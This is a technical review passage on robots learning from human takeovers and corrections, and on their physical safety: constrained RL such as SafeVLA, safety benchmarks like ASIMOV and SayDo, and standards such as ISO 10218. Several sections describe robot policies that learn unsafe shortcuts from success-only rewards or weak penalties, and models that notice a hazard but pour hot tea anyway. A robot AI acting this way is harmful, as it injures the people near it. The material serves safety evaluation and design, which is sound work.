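| Method | Highway, distance | Highway, ended early | Roundabout, completed | Roundabout, ended early | Left turn, completed | Left turn, ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
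| Preference comparisons | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| Delay-aware method | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |

EIL treats the absence of a takeover as approval. On the highway, the car drove faster with EIL than with any other method in the table, and every attempt ended early. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to late takeovers, which led the algorithm to classify many risky moments as good.

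The preference comparison method had the same kind of takeover data, plus 2,200 comparisons between pairs of clips on the highway, roughly one for each takeover, but it did hardly better than HG-DAgger. On this task, people's time was better spent saying how late each takeover was than making separate comparisons. The advantage was much smaller on the left turn, where other cars often crashed and blocked the road.

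The four-point labels matter a good deal. When the researchers replaced people's estimates of their delay with the level of delay they had been asked to aim for, the share of highway attempts that ended early rose from 34% to 58%. Removing the extra attempts that nobody supervised raised it to 50%. Those attempts help because a crash gets level 4 automatically, so the algorithm learns about failures that no person had to catch. Such crashes can happen harmlessly in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

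In a test with a simulated humanoid, the researchers had a program take over instead of a person so they could control the delay and isolate its effect. HG-DAgger's average return was 4,165 with short delays and 3,343 with long ones. The delay-aware method reached 3,863 with long delays, which recovered about three-fifths of the loss but was still worse than HG-DAgger with prompt takeovers.

This is good evidence that algorithms should account for delay, but none of it comes from a physical robot, and the paper doesn't state how many people supervised the car. The method also depends on people noticing in hindsight that they took over late. If someone never saw the cup swing past a guest's face, they wouldn't have taken over, so there would be no takeover to label.

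### Before and after the takeover

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used corrections from a physical arm. In an earlier study, 120 participants had watched a Kinova arm pick up and place objects, and could pause it and correct its path. The analysis turns 876 of those corrections into two sets of preferences. The first compares the corrected path with the path that the robot had planned, matched at 30 points along the way:

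$$V(x^{\text{corrected}}_j) > V(x^{\text{planned}}_j), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 30$$

The second assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person took over at time $t_c$:

$$V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) \qquad \text{for all } t < t_c$$

$V$ is a learned estimate of how good the person considers the robot's current behaviour. It is based on the assumption that the correction was better than the alternative, though not necessarily ideal.

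To check what $V$ had captured, Wang and Fitzgerald used it for two predictions. One was where the person wanted the object to go, on a grid with one-centimetre squares. The other was how many seconds remained until the takeover. The table gives results from the tuning runs, where lower is better in both columns:

| Source of preferences | Error in inferred goal (KL divergence) | Error in time to takeover |
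|---|---|---|
| After takeover, whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| After takeover, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before takeover, steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before takeover, rise then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The correction is the best guide to what the person wanted, and the behaviour before it is the best guide to when they will step in. Combining the point-by-point and steady-decline preferences worked well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were not used in training. A steady decline fits better than a rise followed by a decline, even though many attempts presumably go well at first. The location of the peak is unknown, and estimating it adds another source of error.

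The forecasts are of limited use for preventing accidents. Every recording in the test ended in a takeover, so the model only had to predict when it would come, not whether. A robot that used the model to stop itself might also stop during many good attempts, and this test can't measure how often. The average error of about a second is also longer than most people's reaction time. The analysis leaves out corrections in the last tenth of each planned movement, which for the cup is probably when it meets the saucer. Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a policy on the preferences, so we don't know whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections a robot needs.

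### TRANSIC

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TRANSIC*, use corrections to repair a policy from simulation. They worked on four steps in assembling a small table: pushing the tabletop into a corner, grasping a leg, inserting it and screwing it in. For each step, the method works as follows:

1. A teacher policy learns the task in Isaac Gym from privileged state.
2. A student policy learns from 10,000 of the teacher's successful attempts. It sees only joint readings and a point cloud, which is a set of three-dimensional points like those that depth cameras measure.
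3. The student runs on the real arm. Before each action, the software asks an operator whether to intervene. If so, the operator steers the arm with a six-axis joystick.
4. A second network learns the difference between the arm's joint positions before and after each correction, and a gate learns when to apply it.

The final policy adds the two outputs:

$$a = a^{\text{sim}} + g \cdot a^{\text{correction}}$$

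where $g$ is 1 if the gate expects that a person would have intervened and 0 otherwise. If a tilted camera makes the arm reach a centimetre too low, the correction network can learn to raise it near the object and leave the rest of the movement alone.

The third stage also largely avoids the problem of late takeovers, because the arm waits for the operator's answer. A slow operator lengthens the session but doesn't make the data worse. This suits careful assembly, but not situations where an object keeps moving while the arm waits, such as when a cup is falling.

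Each success rate below comes from 20 trials on the real arm. The simulation-only policy trained with domain randomisation and altered sensor data. The fourth and sixth columns show two alternatives, imitation of real demonstrations with no simulation, and a method called IWR that retrains the whole policy with extra weight on the corrections:

| Task | Attempts with corrections | Corrections | Real data only | Simulation only | IWR | TRANSIC |
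|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push tabletop into corner | 20 | 62 | 40% | 35% | 65% | 100% |
| Grasp leg | 100 | 434 | 25% | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| Insert leg | 90 | 489 | 10% | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| Screw in leg | 17 | 58 | 15% | 35% | 40% | 85% |
| Average | | | 23% | 36% | 46% | 81% |

Jiang and colleagues believe that retraining the whole policy erases skills it learned in simulation. On grasping, IWR did worse than the simulation policy did without any corrections. Keeping the correction in a separate network avoids this loss. That network also needs a gate, because operators intervened only about 20% of the time and without a gate it mostly learns to do nothing. Removing the gate lowered the success rate at screwing from 85% to 55%.

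The average success rate rose to 54% with a quarter of the correction data, 65% with half, 76% with three-quarters and 81% with the full set. Most of the benefit therefore came early. Insertion improved least for the effort. It took the most corrections and still failed more than half the time, probably because it leaves the least room for error. How much it improved is uncertain, since the paper lists the simulation policy's success rate on insertion as 15% in one table and 5% in two others.

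The researchers then made the gap between simulation and reality larger on purpose, in five ways:

| Type of gap | What they changed | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Moved a quarter of the points in the point cloud by up to 3 cm in each direction, 60% of the time | Grasp leg |
| Control | Made the arm stop after 80% to 95% of each commanded movement | Insert leg |
| Robot's body | Fitted fingers 9 cm shorter than the simulated ones | Screw in leg |
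| Dynamics | Covered the tabletop with high-friction tape | Push tabletop into corner |
| Object | Replaced the table leg with a light bulb | Grasp leg |

TRANSIC averaged 77% across the five gaps, and IWR averaged 18%. Corrections collected for a particular gap generally improved TRANSIC further but sometimes made IWR worse. These results support the claim that one method can handle quite different gaps without anyone diagnosing them. They can't show which type of gap is hardest to close, because the tasks differ too.

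The operators' corrections didn't have to be perfect. When the researchers added substantial noise to them, the average fell only from 81% to 76%. But the noise was random, and an operator who always corrected too late or in the wrong direction could lower the average more.

### From HIL-SERL to OHP-RL

TRANSIC copies corrections, so it cannot discover anything better than what the operator did. HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues published in 2025, lets the robot continue learning by trial and error on the hardware. It stores people's takeovers along with the robot's own attempts and trains on both with reinforcement learning. The robot receives a reward for success, so it can improve on the corrections.

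Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, argue that this wastes part of the information. A stored takeover shows what the person did and what followed, but not that they had rejected the robot's action. Their method therefore saves both actions, the person's $a_p$ and the one the robot had proposed, $a_w$. It adds a term to the policy's loss that pulls new actions $\tilde a$ towards the first and away from the second:

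$$L = \beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p \rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w \rVert\big)$$

The weight $\beta(s)$ is a gate that depends on the situation. Where a person took over, its training target is

$$\beta_{\text{target}} = \sigma\big(Q(s, a_p) - Q(s, \tilde a)\big)$$

where $Q$ is the predicted return and $\sigma$ the logistic function. In situations that the robot handled alone, the target is zero.

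Suppose the arm approaches the cup from the side and the person steers it above the handle. If the predicted returns are 0.8 for the person's action and 0.3 for the robot's, the target is 0.62. The target falls to 0.5 once the two predicted returns are equal. The task gives a single reward of 1 for success, so returns lie between 0 and 1, apart from a bonus for varied actions. Without that bonus, the target can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, so the person's action always has some influence, even when its predicted return is lower than the robot's.

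The researchers tested it on a Franka arm, with a network that judged success from camera images. The robot had to press a bell from above, push a ball to a goal, and move a sandbag. These are the success rates after training, with nobody intervening:

| Method | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, copies takeovers | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
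| SILRI, also stays close to people's actions | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Both HIL-SERL and OHP-RL do better than copying alone. OHP-RL's advantage over the strongest alternative is clear only for the ball, since 68% and 66% are practically equal. The success rates for HIL-SERL come from experiments by the developers of a competing method, so they may understate its performance.

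The sandbag also provided a test of imprecise help, in which people only moved the robot away from danger instead of steering it to a useful position. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. OHP-RL's smaller drop is an important advantage because a worried person's first instinct is probably to pull the robot away rather than demonstrate the perfect next movement.

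The evidence for the gate is weaker. It comes from the bell, the easiest task, where a constant weight of 0.5 gave 76% and the full method 100%. A gate trained towards 0.5 wherever people had intervened, and towards zero elsewhere, also reached 100%, though the robot took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4. Reducing the weight in situations the robot can handle alone seems to matter more than the exact formula. Preferences without the reward for success gave only 34%.

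Mo and colleagues measured human effort by how often people took over, and that rate fell during training. A falling rate can mean that the robot needs less help, but Zhu's work suggests it can also mean that people have become more tolerant of its mistakes. The unsupervised tests help rule this out for task success, but they don't show whether people became more tolerant of rough or risky movements during the task.

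### RECAP

The methods so far train fairly small policies on single tasks. RECAP, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applies a similar idea to a large VLA. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes the resulting model, a version of the company's $\pi_{0.6}$ policy that can learn from its own experience. RECAP combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, people's corrections and labels for how each attempt ended.

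A separate value function first learns to predict how well an attempt will go from a given moment. The difference between what happened and what it predicted is the advantage. RECAP reduces this to a yes or no:

$$I_t = \mathbf{1}\big[A(o_t, a_t) > \epsilon\big]$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded actions, both with and without this indicator as part of its input:

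$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t) + \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid I_t, o_t)\big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ balances the two parts. When the robot is in use, the indicator is set to "yes", so the policy favours actions like those that went better than expected.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the value function predicts that the arm needs 80 more steps to put the cup on its saucer. Ten steps later, it predicts another 60. The prediction fell by 20 in 10 steps, so the advantage is +10 and the indicator is "yes". If the arm instead fumbles the handle during those 10 steps and the prediction rises to 95, the advantage is −25 and the indicator is "no". The policy still learns from the fumble as an example of what to do when the indicator is "no".

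This resembles the way Torne and colleagues include scores in the robot's instruction. *ExToken* (2026) points out that it has practical benefits for large models, because the policy can use poor attempts as well as good ones and training remains a form of supervised learning, with no need for policy-gradient updates. Engineers can also repeat the process as the robot gathers more experience.

Corrections could enter this scheme in two ways. Engineers could mark every action by a person as "yes", which assumes that people's actions are always better. Or they could use the value function to label these actions like any others, so that a clumsy correction might be marked "no". However, the value function may be least accurate in the unusual situations where people step in.

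The threshold affects safety as well as performance. Earlier work always set $\epsilon$ to zero and amplified the effect of the "yes" when the policy was run on the robot. According to *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, strong amplification pushes the robot towards extreme actions and leads to aggressive behaviour. Choosing the threshold during training is a gentler way to make the policy selective. Neither method improves safety if the value function measures only speed and success, because a fast swing past somebody's face would then count as "yes".

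### What each route costs

The table compares how much human and robot time five routes take. Two rows rely on assumed times. The TRANSIC row uses two minutes per attempt, including corrections and reset. The row for comparisons in simulation uses ten seconds of a person's time for each of the 8,000 comparisons, although a program made them in the experiment by Cao and colleagues.

| Route | Human time | Robot time | Resets on the robot | Demonstrated tasks and success |
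|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with scripted demonstrations (FetchMan) | No ratings or corrections | None | None | Fetch a bowl, 73% |
| Simulation with comparisons (Cao and colleagues) | About 1,300 minutes, estimated | None | None | Carry a cube to a goal, 95% |
| Simulation, then corrections (TRANSIC) | About 450 minutes, estimated | About 7.6 hours, estimated | 227, one per attempt | Four steps of table assembly, 81% on average |
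| Hardware with an automatic reward (ROBOMETER) | Not reported | About 40 minutes | One per attempt | Take a bowl from a rack, 85% |
| Hardware with takeovers (OHP-RL) | Reported only as a takeover rate | Not reported | One per attempt | Bell, ball and sandbag, 79% on average |

The routes can't be ranked by success rate because the tasks differ so much. The human times also leave out engineering work, such as writing FetchMan's scripted controller or TRANSIC's simulated rewards. ROBOMETER's 40 minutes doesn't include the earlier training of the VLA the robot started from, which used many other recordings. Papers should report the operator's total time, including time spent watching, since someone who must be ready to take over can't do anything else.

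Simulation is still clearly better at the start of learning. TRANSIC's student needed 10,000 successful attempts for each task. At two minutes each, those alone would keep one physical arm running nonstop for nearly two weeks, and the teacher would have failed many times before it could produce them. TRANSIC's few hundred real attempts were enough to correct a policy but not to create one, as the 23% average for real data alone shows. A simulator can also restart attempts from an identical state, which FetchMan's training required.

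Training on the physical robot is better where the simulator's physics is poor. A sandbag changes shape as the gripper lifts it, and the path of a pushed ball depends on small variations in friction. Building an accurate model of either could take longer than training on the real thing. The cup and saucer fall in between. The arm could learn to reach, grasp and carry in simulation, and an operator could then spend an afternoon correcting its motion over the last few centimetres above the china. If the task also included folding the napkin, the arm should probably learn that part on the real cloth.

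## Physical safety and what ratings cannot show

A rater can watch a video of a robot arm putting a cup on its saucer and approve, without knowing that the cup nearly slipped or that the tea was hot enough to scald. Raters also see a few hundred attempts at most, and a robot in regular use could make that many in a day. Ratings are therefore weak evidence about physical harm, and engineers have to add measurements, limits and hardware that don't depend on raters' judgments.

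### What the video leaves out

Suppose the cup comes down at 20 centimetres a second. If the saucer stops it within a millimetre, the stop takes 10 milliseconds and the average force is about 7 newtons, counting only the cup's 350 grams. If it stops within a tenth of a millimetre, the average force is about 70 newtons. The frames of an ordinary video are 33 milliseconds apart, so either impact can fall between two frames, and the two landings look the same.

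A weak grip is just as hard to see. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, two fingertips pressing with 4.4 newtons each can support 3.52 newtons, only slightly more than the cup's weight of 3.43 newtons. The grip looks firm, but accelerating the cup upward at 0.3 metres per second squared would make it slip.

Sensors or simulator logs could supply most of what is missing:

| Hidden hazard | Sensor on a real robot | Record in a simulator |
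|---|---|---|
| Hard contact | Force sensor in the wrist | Contact force at every physics step |
| Grip about to slip | Touch sensors in the fingertips | Grip force and friction, compared with the load |
| Near miss out of view | Second camera or laser scanner | Smallest distance between robot and person |
| Heat | Thermal camera | Only what someone has added to the scene |

Heat is in the last row because simulators built for robot motion don't usually calculate temperature. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for general-purpose models that control robots, works around such gaps by letting simulated objects carry tags, such as one for the substance a liquid represents. Pouring the liquid passes its tag to the new container. A program can then check whether the robot has handed somebody a cup of boiling water, but not how hot the handle has become.

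Raters judge visible hazards well. For *SafeStage* (2026), reviewers labelled 240 simulated attempts as safe or unsafe without seeing the automatic checks' verdicts. They agreed with about 96% of the checks' "unsafe" verdicts, and the checks caught about 99% of the attempts that reviewers called unsafe. But *SafeStage* cautions that brief contacts and small clearance violations may be hard to see in a video. Some of the "unsafe" verdicts that reviewers rejected, about 4%, may therefore have been correct.

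### No accidents in 300 attempts

If each attempt has a probability $p$ of causing harm, and the attempts are independent, the probability of 300 attempts without harm is $(1-p)^{300}$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

A clean record over 300 attempts is therefore compatible with harm in about 1% of them. At 1,000 attempts a day, that could mean ten harmful events every day. For small probabilities, the number of clean attempts needed is roughly $3/p$, which grows quickly:

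| Rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed | Robot time at two minutes each | Events at 1,000 attempts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days | 1 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 14 months | 3 or 4 a year |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 11 years | 1 every 2.7 years |

Even these figures are optimistic. Suppose the 300 attempts took place in 30 kitchens, ten in each, and the danger comes from something in the kitchen, such as a low glass shelf. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to 9.5%. If raters notice only half of all harmful events, the true rate could be as high as about 2% even when they notice none in 300 independent attempts. Retraining the policy also restarts the count, because the earlier attempts tested a different policy.

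Preferences over ordinary attempts provide even less information about rare harm. Suppose a fast policy scalds someone once in 10,000 attempts, and raters compare it with a slower, safer one in 400 pairs. The chance that none of the pairs shows a scald is 96%. In that case, the raters see only that one arm is faster, and the reward model learns to give faster attempts higher rewards. Adding more raters per pair doesn't help, because they would all watch the same harmless videos. If a scald does appear, everyone will reject that attempt, but as in the example of the gamble, unanimous answers don't show how much worse it was.

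Testers can learn more by staging the danger. Suppose a guest leans across the table in 1 attempt in 500. If testers stage this 300 times and nobody gets hurt, the upper limit on the injury rate is 1% of such cases, or 1 in 50,000 of all attempts. Without staging, testers would need about 150,000 attempts with no injuries to reach the same limit. The result covers only this one danger, and the 1 in 50,000 figure is too low if guests lean across more often than the testers assumed. The scene also has to leave the robot a safe option. *SafeStage* kept a task only if the robot could complete it safely and a direct unsafe action would trigger the hazard.

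Current policies behave unsafely so often in staged tests that rare-event statistics aren't needed to show it. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), the main policies tested completed the task unsafely in 6% to 12% of attempts and failed unsafely in another 15% to 37%. Unsafe successes matter most for training, because a reward based only on success would reinforce them.

### A penalty or a limit

The simplest way to include safety in training is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose the robot earns 10 for swinging the cup past the guest but hits them in 1 attempt in 100, while it earns 8 for a detour and hits them in 1 in 10,000. With a penalty of 50 per hit, the swing is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 on average and the detour about 8, so the policy learns to swing. The penalty has to exceed about 202 before the detour scores higher. If someone later doubles the reward for the task, the penalty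 has to exceed about 404, and the engineer gets no warning that the old value no longer works.

The alternative is to keep harm out of the reward and give it a limit of its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, write this constrained objective as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

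where $c_i$ is the cost of one kind of violation and $b_i$ is the most the policy may incur on average. In the example, a limit of one hit per 1,000 attempts rules out always swinging, however much the task pays.

In practice, the algorithm still uses a penalty, but it adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during training:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C - b)$$

Here $J_C$ is the policy's current average cost and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is under it, but never drops below zero. In the example, the weight would settle near 202 without anyone calculating that figure, and it would adjust automatically if the reward doubled. An engineer chooses how much harm to tolerate, which is easier to discuss and defend than how many seconds an injury is worth.

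However, the limit applies only to the average. A policy that swings past the guest in 9% of attempts and takes the detour in the rest hits someone about once in 1,000 attempts, so it stays within the limit even though it is dangerous in those 9%. The limit also covers only harm that the cost function measures.

### SafeVLA in simulation

Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated household robot to find an object, to pick one up, or to do both. They started from a policy that had learned by imitation and defined five kinds of violation:

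- colliding or getting stuck in a tight corner
- hitting something that the robot saw earlier but that is now out of view
- disturbing fragile objects near the target
- knocking down a precariously placed object, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Each violation costs 1. The comparison policies used reinforcement learning too, one with a reward for the task alone and one with the same costs subtracted from its reward. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per attempt:

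| Task | Task reward only | Costs subtracted from reward | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's total cost was 83.58% lower than that of the policy trained only on the task, and its success rate averaged about three percentage points higher. Training with the costs subtracted from the reward worked much worse. A badly chosen penalty probably doesn't explain this, because Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed weights, and none that met the cost limit matched the success rate of the adjustable weight.

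The algorithm wasn't the only cause of the improvement, since a constraint can't teach a robot to avoid a danger it never meets in training. Training with the same algorithm in simple one-room scenes without the staged dangers raised the safety cost on the object-finding task from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than with the subtracted penalty. The success rate fell to 64.5%, so the simpler rooms probably also taught the robot less about getting around.

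SafeVLA was also safer when it couldn't succeed. On tasks chosen so that every policy would fail, its average safety cost was 2.2, against 71.7 for a policy trained only to complete the task, which kept trying and colliding with things.

The remaining number of violations is high for a home. Fetching an object still involved about eight violations per attempt, partly because each step of a repeated collision can count separately. Zhang and colleagues set each limit at 20% of the violations recorded for the policy trained only on the task, so the limit reflects how unsafe that policy was, not how much harm a household would accept. They also report that SafeVLA eliminated attempts with more than 10 violations, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 8.1 for fetching unless the claim refers to one of the easier tasks. Each task had 171 to 200 test scenes, too few to learn much about events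 rarer than about 1 in 60.

Most hazards that are not visible in a video are also missing from the simulated costs. None measures contact force or heat, and none involves a person. Brushing against a door and touching a lit stove both receive a cost of 1, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real use would need weights for severity. They also tested five more kinds of violation suggested by GPT-4, on which SafeVLA's cost was 0.5, compared with 11.1 for the task-only policy. But the original five categories already covered at least 95% of those violations, so this is weak evidence that the robot would avoid a new kind of danger. They ran the policy on a physical robot for one picking task and describe its obstacle avoidance as consistent with the simulation, but give no success rate or cost.

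*ShieldVLA* (2026) addresses the weakness of average limits. It trains a network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current position. The policy pursues the reward while the robot can do so, but learns only to recover near the boundary where violations become unavoidable. The paper reports safety costs 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average and a success rate 13 points higher over five benchmarks. A VLM assigns the safety scores using a written rubric, which saves labelling but reintroduces the limits of judging from images.

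### Judging dangerous instructions

Raters can also catch danger before the robot moves, for example by answering the safety question about each step of a plan. ASIMOV, a group of benchmarks from Google DeepMind, collects such judgements on a larger scale. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, built from photographs of homes and offices and reports of injuries treated in American hospitals. Language models turned these into situations with instructions, and people voted on whether following each instruction would be undesirable. One item shows an object and asks about placing either paper or a finger under it, so the answer depends on what the object is.

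The collection has 2.9 million instructions, but only 1,140 have human labels. The highest agreement with those labels was 84.3%, from a model that had a written list of safety rules in its prompt. A language model wrote the rules, and automatic revision improved them. Agreement rose from 68.7% to 80.6% for one list after another model searched for situations where its rules gave the wrong answer and amended them.

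The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each image paired with a physical limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". Five people judged each written scenario and each video, and the researchers removed items on which the raters disagreed too much. For videos, they required 60% agreement, and a standard deviation below one second in the raters' answers about the last moment to step in. Five raters always reach 60% agreement on a yes-or-no question, because at least three must give the same answer, so the 60% cut-off filters only questions with more options. For images, at least 80% of raters had to agree that an object violating the limit was present.

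The best models of September 2025 did well with text and much worse with the rest:

| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Say whether the risk is highly severe | 88.7% correct, same three models |
| Say how an action changes the risk | 74% correct, top score |
| Judge the severity after the action | 66% correct, top score |
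| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Violations in at least 38.6% of cases |

GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40 points lower on videos than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. The scores may overstate the models' accuracy, because removing disputed items removes many of the hardest ones.

People can agree very closely when the task is well defined. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), human experts and GPT-6 Astra reviewed 1,697 proposed examples and jointly accepted 91%. Experts looked again at the rest, and 65 were dropped. People who then judged models' decisions about the risky scenes agreed with each other 99% of the time. Because these cases had already been screened, people may disagree more about risks in an ordinary kitchen.

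Google DeepMind introduced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a reasoning model that supervises a VLA refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores on the new benchmark. Google DeepMind claims that Gemini Robotics ER 2 is its safest robotics model on tests of following safety limits and detecting people nearby.

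### Knowing about a hazard and avoiding it

Correctly answering "burns" when asked about a hot cup is only the first step in keeping a guest safe. A robot also has to notice the guest, work out where its own arm will be, choose a different movement and carry it out in time. Jindal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average. An arm moving at one metre a second travels 75 centimetres in that time.

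*SayDo* tests the difference by giving models hazardous tasks in settings from chat to control of a simulated robot. It counts how often the model carries out the dangerous action, including after a user objects to a refusal. It also records whether the model had flagged the hazard beforehand, mentioned it without treating it as a danger, or not mentioned it at all. A model that overlooks the hot tea needs better perception or more knowledge, but one that notes the danger and pours anyway needs training on its actions. The test also includes harmless tasks as controls, to show whether a model gets a good safety score by refusing everything.

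Avoiding harm depends partly on skill. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, the policies that completed more tasks were generally also safer, probably because a clumsy arm is more likely to fail and to hit things. Training a robot to do its task better should therefore prevent some accidents. It won't help when the task itself is dangerous, because a more skilful robot would be more likely to complete it.

### Protections that don't depend on judgement

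*VLSA* (2025) argues that safety learned through reinforcement learning remains a soft objective, and that a robot also needs an explicit layer that enforces limits while it runs. The simplest limits are on speed and force. Halving an arm's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. A force limit stops the motors when they meet more resistance than expected, which protects a guest from a blunt gripper but much less from a knife. A push of 10 newtons is harmless when spread over a square centimetre of padding, but the same push through a tenth of a square millimetre of blade produces a thousand times the pressure. A robot can also stay within both limits and still pour hot tea on someone.

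Separation means that the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it. A simplified calculation of the distance needed is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r t_s$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the time the system takes to react and $t_s$ the time the arm takes to stop. If someone walks in at 1.6 metres a second, the arm moves at 1, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops in 0.3, the distance is 0.89 metres. If the arm moves at a quarter of the speed and brakes equally hard, 0.31 metres is enough. This works well in a factory, but a robot that hands people their tea has to come within reach of them and must rely on low speed and force instead.

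An emergency stop overrides the policy, but like a takeover, it depends on someone noticing the danger in time. Stopping can also cause harm. If the gripper opens when it loses power, it drops the cup it is holding, so the fingers should stay closed by default.

Developers combine these protections with learned ones. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes high-level reasoning about safety alongside low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. If a learned check misses 1 danger in 100 and a laser scanner misses 1 in 1,000, they would both miss only 1 danger in 100,000, provided their failures are independent. But two checks that use the same camera both fail when a tea towel covers the lens. Parada describes a stop for Gemini Robotics ER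 2 that a VLM triggers when it sees someone approach, which is useful but still depends on learned judgement.

### What standards and law require

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its revision in early 2025 was the first major one since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Part 1 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for safe design, risk reduction and the information supplied with a robot. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, since the danger also depends on the tool and workplace added later. Its published scope makes no separate provision for robots that learn. It also excludes medical and healthcare robots, service robots and consumer products, such as a robot that serves tea at home.

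The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary of the EU's Machinery Regulation, lists six categories of higher-risk product that an independent body must assess before sale. One category is safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure a safety function. A learned person detector sold to trigger a robot's emergency stop could fall into this category because of its safety function, but a policy for placing cups would not do so merely because it was learned. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to build the stop from conventional sensors and fixed rules, which is probably good for safety too.

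It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stopped learning before it was sold. Cristal Standards (2025), an industry source, describes a reading that includes such networks, because their unpredictability comes from training whether or not they keep learning. That reading has no official force, but it would bring most learned safety components under independent assessment. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to The Art of Service's *EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230)*, a compliance vendor's guide. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, explains that it will then bind manufacturers directly in every member state, without national laws to implement it.
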